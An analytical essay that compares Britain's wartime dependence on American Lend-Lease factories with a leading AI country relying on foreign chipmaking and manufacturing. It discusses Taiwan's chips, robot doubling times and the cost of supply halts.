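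British scientists had helped to show that an atomic bomb was feasible, and many of them joined the American project, but the plants that made the uranium and plutonium were in the United States. In August 1946 Congress ended the sharing of atomic information. Britain already had much of the knowledge, but it had to build its own plants and did not test a bomb until October 1952.

### Where Britain's debts came from

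Sayers calls Britain at the end of the war "the greatest debtor in the history of the world". Between September 1939 and June 1945 its financial position abroad worsened by £4.2 billion, about nine-tenths of its national income in 1938. Britain sold £1.1 billion of foreign assets and took on £2.9 billion of new debts, and most of the rest came from its reserves. Its net income from abroad fell from £168 million in 1938 to £50 million in 1945.

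It would be natural to suppose that Britain had spent all this on American weapons, but his accounts show otherwise. They divide the total by region, up to the end of 1945:

| Region | Assets sold (£ billion) | New debts (£ billion) | Total, including requisitioned balances (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Canada | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rest of the sterling area | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
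| Other countries | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **1.1** | **3.5** | **4.7** |

Only about a tenth of the total involved the United States. Britain's deficit with the United States was much larger, at £6.3 billion, but American aid covered £5.4 billion of it, net of what Britain gave in return. Lend-Lease therefore kept Britain's debts from growing much larger. Most of the new debt was sterling balances held by countries such as India and Egypt.

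Early cash purchases drained Britain's reserves, which fell from £503 million in August 1939 to £108 million at the end of 1940. The reserves had recovered to £610 million by December 1945, but exports took longer to recover. These figures use a broader count of reserves than the one the British and American governments argued over in 1944.

In 1945 the United States had leverage over Britain because Britain needed the future output of American farms and factories. Britain could not put off buying American food, machinery and raw materials, because much of Europe and Asia was in ruins and few other countries had any to spare. India was Britain's largest creditor but could not dictate terms to it. Britain could delay repaying India because the debt was in sterling and India was not supplying most of what British industry needed next.

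### American gold and the dollar

American negotiators also had the advantage of lending the currency everyone wanted. Macmillan's textbook section *Economy* argues that American dominance resulted partly from the Bretton Woods system, not only from the war. Under the 1944 agreements, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at a fixed price.

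The United States could make that promise because it held most of the world's monetary gold, which it had not acquired through Lend-Lease. American reserves rose by about $7.5 billion in 1939 and 1940, before Lend-Lease began, as frightened Europeans moved their money across the Atlantic and the Allies paid cash for arms. Over roughly the same period, Britain's reserves fell by $1.6 billion, even though it also paid with newly mined gold from the Empire. American reserves then fell by more than $2 billion between the end of 1941 and the end of 1945, while Lend-Lease was at its height.

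### Canada supplied Britain too

Supplying an ally from its own factories was not enough to make a country dominant, since Canada did so without becoming a great power. Canada provided about $3.4 billion in grants and other aid to the sterling area, or roughly $290 per Canadian, compared with about $240 per American in Lend-Lease to the British Empire. Canada's factories were also safe from bombing and stayed in Canada, its economy grew nearly as fast as the American one, and it lent Britain a large sum after the war.

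Canada gained an industrial economy and some diplomatic influence, but supplying Britain did not give it the power to set the rules of world trade. Its economy was too small. In 1938 Canada and the other three large dominions together had a GDP of $115 billion, one-seventh of the American total. Canada's industry also depended on American parts and machinery, which it had to buy with American dollars. Its European customers could not pay in dollars, so its reserves of gold and American dollars fell from about $1.5 billion at the end of 1945 to $0.5 billion two years later, and in November 1947 it had to restrict imports from the United States.

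### The Soviet Union received aid and became the second power

The Soviet Union also relied on Lend-Lease, and it suffered far worse destruction than Britain. In 1950 its GDP per head was less than a third of the American level and well under half of Britain's, yet it still became the only serious rival to the United States.

The Soviet Union's own arms factories did much to limit its dependence on the United States. They built about 103,000 tanks and self-propelled guns during the war, slightly more than American factories and three and a half times as many as British ones. In 1945 the Soviet Union had some 12 million people under arms, and its army occupied much of eastern and central Europe. It asked the United States for a $6 billion loan that January and never got one, but it could keep its army in place without American money.

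But Britain also made most of its own weapons, so owning arms factories does not explain why the Soviet Union overtook it. The Soviet Union had three and a half times Britain's population, a government that could force its people to accept very low living standards, and little need to import food. Britain had to earn dollars to feed itself, and it continued to depend on imports after the fighting stopped, when Soviet dependence fell quickly.

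### How much ownership explains

Factory ownership explains a good deal of American leverage over Britain in 1945 and 1946 and most of the American lead in ships and atomic weapons, but much less of the overall American lead. Measured proportionally, about 70 per cent of the 1944 gap between the American and British economies already existed in 1938. Most of the wartime growth that widened the gap came from arming American forces, and would probably have happened without Lend-Lease once the United States was at war.

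Britain would have been stronger in 1945 if it could have built more of its supplies at home, but it lacked the workers. Even if every factory making Packard engines and Sherman tanks had been in Britain, the country would still have had fewer than 50 million people, imported much of its food, and borrowed heavily to fight around the world.

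## Could a leading AI country have its industry built abroad?

Britain turned to American factories because it had too few workers and machines. The United States could face a similar shortage if it were first to develop AI that matched people at mental work. Such AI could design robots and plan factories, but most of the workers and machines that could build them are in other countries.

### Why most manufacturing might happen abroad

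In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could grow until it produced almost everything. He expects most manufacturing after human-level AI to take place outside the United States, even if American AI is far ahead, though he describes his conclusions as tentative.

He argues that AI's plans and designs are worth most when combined with manual workers, machines and raw materials, which AI cannot supply and which are mostly abroad. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers. In his example, American AI tells German workers how to use their existing machines to build better ones, such as robots. The first robots would then be in Germany, and they would build the next generation there too. The American government could forbid such sales, but its companies would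 lose a great deal of revenue and perhaps lose their customers to Chinese AI.

The early part of an industrial explosion might depend especially on where workers live. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a first stage in which AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and giving them advice. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced people. Manufacturing employs 30 million people in the European Union and 13 million in the United States, according to *Deterrence at Scale*, a 2026 essay from the Center for a New American Security. China has far more factory workers than either, but the United States could not rely on them because China is its main rival in AI.

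Production abroad would not necessarily make the host countries dominant. Forethought leaves open whether American companies could still take most of the profit. Davidson thinks a single AI company might do so by charging monopoly prices, while competition between several might leave most of the gains with the German manufacturers. He also asks whether American companies could gradually buy up the world's factories. He estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so at present prices a buyer spending $1 trillion a year would need two centuries to acquire half of it, even if the total stopped growing. Finally, he asks whether the companies could prevent foreign firms from copying the new technology by instructing their AI not to help.

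### Building up at home while trading

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that an AI leader could trade while building up its own industry. It could sell software, medicines and other products abroad and spend the earnings on raw materials and labour for a robot economy at home. He thinks a lead of six months might be enough, because foreign companies would still be copying one generation of machines when the leader had moved on to the next. He compares new factories abroad to those Europeans built in their colonies, which did not give the colonies control.

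Davidson objected that the leader would need the cooperation of companies with rare skills. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. It could reject a poor offer and wait for another AI developer to catch up. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could buy ASML, or build its own machines with parts from ASML's suppliers. Davidson thought that building the machines this way would still take many months.

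A simple calculation shows how much depends on the growth rates. Suppose a quarter of the world's robots are in the leading country and the rest are abroad, where they double in number every 12 months:

- If the leader's robots also double every 12 months, its share stays at a quarter.
- If they double every nine months, its share reaches half in a little under five years.
- If they double every three months, its share reaches half in about six months.

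Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on industry growing much faster at home than abroad. He expects the leading company to keep its best AI for itself, which would help. But a company that sold its best AI abroad would earn more at first and speed up foreign industry. The American government might have to prevent those sales, and Davidson doubts this would be easy.

### How far American AI already relies on other countries

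The United States could not avoid relying on foreign industry for AI today. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but the equipment in them came from many countries. The most sophisticated chipmaking machines come from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and advanced chip plants are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The United States also imports most of its large electrical transformers, and North American buyers wait an average of more than two years for them.

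They also point to limited American electricity supplies and growing local opposition to data centres. American governments could address both, for instance by approving power lines faster, but they could not quickly replace the foreign companies that make chips and chipmaking machines.

American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them. Taiwan produces 90 per cent of the world's high-end chips, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* (2026). In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market, the business of making chips to other companies' designs, at over 78 per cent. Tung represents Taiwan in Singapore and has a reason to stress the island's importance, but the two figures are compatible because foundries also make many less advanced chips.

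TSMC is building a complex in Arizona and has raised its planned investment there to $265 billion. Cirrone reports that work on the fifth phase was due to begin in early December 2026 (*Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*, 2026). The complex is to have ten chip factories, but La Nouvelle Tribune expects it to hold only about 30 per cent of TSMC's most advanced capacity when complete (*Course à l'IA*, 2026). Most of the rest would still be in Taiwan.

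Other forecasts differ because they measure different things. Pollard and Brown (2026), in *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*, cite an industry estimate that the United States could have at least 28 per cent of the world's advanced capacity. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, puts the US share of world chip output in 2030 at only about 10 per cent, but that figure includes ordinary chips.

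Replacing Taiwanese production is also slow. TSMC announced its American plans in 2020. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first factory was still increasing its output in July 2026, and that the third would not receive its equipment until September 2027. Packard, by comparison, took about 16 months from its contract to full production of the Merlin.

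Chips made in Arizona may still have to go overseas before they can be used. TechSpot reports that when TSMC made its first wafer of Nvidia AI chips there, the chips had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which connects a processor to its memory and other components. According to Pollard and Brown, TSMC has since started building a packaging plant in Arizona.

### Buying goods, owning plant and importing machines

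An AI leader could use foreign industry in several ways, and they would leave it with different things if the partnership ended.

Buying finished goods is the quickest option. American companies already buy Taiwanese chips, much as Britain obtained Sherman tanks. The buyer can use the goods at once and does not need workers to make them. But if deliveries stop, it has only its stocks and whatever it can make itself.

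Owning factories abroad might give the leading country more of the profit and let its managers run them. The country would still have to obey the host government, as Britain did with the machinery it owned at Packard. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly point out that host countries can tax and inspect data centres and require foreign operators to work with local partners. Ownership also does not protect facilities from attack. In March 2026 Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

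Importing machines and building factories at home takes longer, but it keeps the factories under the leader's own laws. The Arizona complex is partly an example of this, although a Taiwanese company owns it. The CNAS essay recommends the same approach for weapons, with allied companies opening plants in the United States. Its author heads the American subsidiary of Helsing, a European defence company, and acknowledges a commercial interest in the idea. The wartime record supports her preference for plants in the United States, but they could still depend on foreign parts and engineers for years.

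Imported robots would be far more valuable if they could build more robots. Suppose a country imports 100 robots that, with the right factories and materials, can double their number every year. After three years it has 800. If it imports 100 household robots that cannot build anything, it still has 100. The leader would therefore want to import robots that can build more robots, and a host country that understood this might prefer to sell only robots that cannot.

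### The wartime problems applied to AI

Writers on AI do not seem to have applied the history of Lend-Lease to this question, so the comparison below is an inference from the wartime cases.

| Problem | In the war | Does it carry over? | For an AI leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Britain ran short of dollars | Mostly not | It could pay in money or AI services, but might have to share its profits |
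| Design transfer | Packard redrew the Merlin | Partly | AI could prepare designs faster, but hosts would learn from them |
| Allocation | American forces came first when weapons were scarce | Yes | A host could keep scarce goods for itself |
| Transport | Sinkings and convoy suspensions delayed supplies | Yes | China could blockade Taiwan |
| Upkeep | Imported machines needed imported parts | Yes, at first | It would need foreign parts until its own industry could make them |
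| Political terms | The United States asked for freer trade | Yes, for both sides | Hosts could tax and regulate, while the leader could restrict access to AI |
| Cut-off | Lend-Lease ended almost without notice | Yes, for both sides | Hosts could stop deliveries, and the leader could withdraw its AI |

Unlike Britain, the United States would probably not run out of money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Dividing the profits could be harder than raising the money. Rolls-Royce owned the Merlin design but earned little from the engines Packard built, so a country with the best designs might not get most of the profits. A company such as ASML, which has no real competitor, could demand a share of the new industry as well as payment for its machines.

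Sending designs abroad would also spread knowledge. Once a foreign factory could make an advanced robot, the host country would have samples to take apart and the tools to build more. The leading country might instruct its AI not to help with copying, but local engineers could use a rival's AI. Britain similarly had little control over who learned from the Merlin engines built in Detroit.

A signed contract would give limited protection in an emergency, as Britain found after Pearl Harbor. If the host country needed chips or robots for its own defence, it would probably keep them, and seats on a joint board might not help the AI leader any more than they helped Britain. The leader could reduce this risk by spreading its orders among several countries, but only for goods that several of them could make.

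In 1940 Britain ordered Merlin engines from a factory that German bombers could not reach, whereas Taiwan, the main source of American AI chips, lies close to China. American officials have warned technology companies that a blockade could cut off Taiwan's exports, according to World Trade Scanner. Jacobs cites a 2022 industry report that forecast an 11 per cent fall in American output if the supply of chips stopped. Chips, unlike tanks, are light enough to travel by air, but a blockade could also stop aircraft and Taiwan's fuel imports.

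A lack of replacements and servicing would cause trouble more slowly than it did in the war. Data centre operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years, so existing centres could keep running for some time after deliveries stopped, but chipmaking machines need regular servicing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from an American AI company, expects tighter limits on servicing to help hold back Chinese chipmakers, who rely partly on foreign equipment. An AI leader that depended on foreign machines would have the same weakness if its suppliers turned against it.

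The leading country and its hosts could both set political terms. Jacobs reports that the American government has already used the threat of higher tariffs to press Taiwan for more investment in the United States. The hosts would have leverage too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing capacity could cause real harm by taking it offline. A host given poor terms might also offer its chips or machines to China.

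The risk of a cut-off would probably be greatest when one side no longer needed the other. The United States ended Lend-Lease after the Allies' common enemies had surrendered. An AI leader might end a partnership once its own robots could make chips, and a host country might do so once it had equally good AI. Until then, either could seriously damage the other by cutting off trade, which would give both a reason to keep trading.

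### What a six-month halt would cost

Most Lend-Lease goods were weapons, fuel and food, which the Allies used up. A late convoy could lead to deaths or a lost battle, but the Allies could not have used the tanks it carried to build more tanks. In an industrial explosion, a late shipment of machines would also delay everything those machines would have built.

The following illustration assumes that industry grows by doubling at regular intervals and that a halt stops the whole growth loop. For six months, nobody adds any robots, chips or factories, although existing ones keep working. Growth then resumes at the old rate. At any later date:

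share of output missing = 1 − 2^(−length of halt ÷ doubling time)

If industry doubles every 12 months, a six-month halt costs it half a doubling. It ends up 29 per cent smaller than it would have been. If it doubles every three months, the halt costs two doublings and leaves it 75 per cent smaller. The loss is smaller if growth only slows to half speed:

| Doubling time | Growth stops for six months | Growth runs at half speed for six months |
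|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 29% smaller | 16% smaller |
| 6 months | 50% smaller | 29% smaller |
| 3 months | 75% smaller | 50% smaller |

The industry stays permanently six months behind its old path. If growth keeps accelerating, each of those months represents more lost growth. A rival that kept doubling every three months would quadruple in size during the halt.

These doubling times are guesses. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots would at first take on the order of a year to double in number, and that the growth rate would double after one to five doublings. On those assumptions, the doubling time would fall from 12 months to three in roughly one to eight years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

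The longest wartime gap between Arctic convoys was 273 days, or about nine months. A complete halt of that length would leave an industry that doubles every 12 months 40 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and one that doubles every three months 87 per cent smaller. But the gap closed only one supply route, and goods still reached the Soviet Union through the Pacific and Iran. Losing one foreign supplier would stop all growth only if every new factory needed its product and nobody else could provide it. Advanced chips come closer to meeting those conditions than steel or motors do.

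A stockpile would help, but a growing industry would use it up quickly. Suppose the AI leader stored enough chips for six months at its current rate of use. The stock would last a little over five months if use doubled every 12 months, and less than four if use doubled every three.

Companies today lose far less from delay than they would in an industrial explosion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a typical 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would reduce its lifetime value by about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent. A one-year halt would leave an industry that doubles every year at half the size it would otherwise have reached. These figures are not directly comparable, because one measures a project's value and the other an industry's output, but they suggest that companies planning for ordinary growth would hold smaller stocks and fewer spare suppliers than a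 country would want in such an explosion.

### How the American position differs from Britain's

In 1940 Britain relied on an economy much larger than its own, whereas the United States would be the larger partner in any arrangement with a single ally. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy, quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, puts the American economy at $30 trillion and those of its allies and partners at $35 trillion combined. The allies could match the United States only by acting jointly.

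The United States also protects many of these countries, including Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. Taiwan has no formal alliance with the United States, but it buys American weapons and hopes for American help in a war. A government that depended on American forces would hesitate to stop selling chips to American companies. In Lend-Lease the supplier was also the stronger power, so it could set terms for Britain with much less fear of the consequences.

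But a small country can supply something that a large one cannot replace. Taiwan's share of world output is a poor measure of the harm that losing its chips would do, just as an alloy's price is a poor measure of its importance to a tank factory. American protection of Taiwan also has to remain credible. In May 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed a $14 billion sale of American weapons to Taiwan, and La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Washington made no clear decision afterwards.

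Unlike Britain in 1940, a leading AI country might also grow large enough to leave the partnership. Forethought considers a country that produces more than half the world's output after developing advanced AI. Even if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, that country would still have the largest share and could then outgrow the others. Davidson thinks it more plausible that the country would reduce its trade gradually. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output today, so it would first have to grow much faster than its partners while still relying on them.

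AI could shorten the early stages of building abroad. Advanced AI could probably redraw an engine like the Merlin in a small fraction of the time Packard's engineers needed, and could teach workers an unfamiliar process on the job. But Packard also had to wait for machine tools. If these took just as long to arrive, production would start earlier, but by less than the time saved on design. The leading AI country would gain most if AI could also speed up toolmaking, but many of the factories that make machine tools are abroad too.
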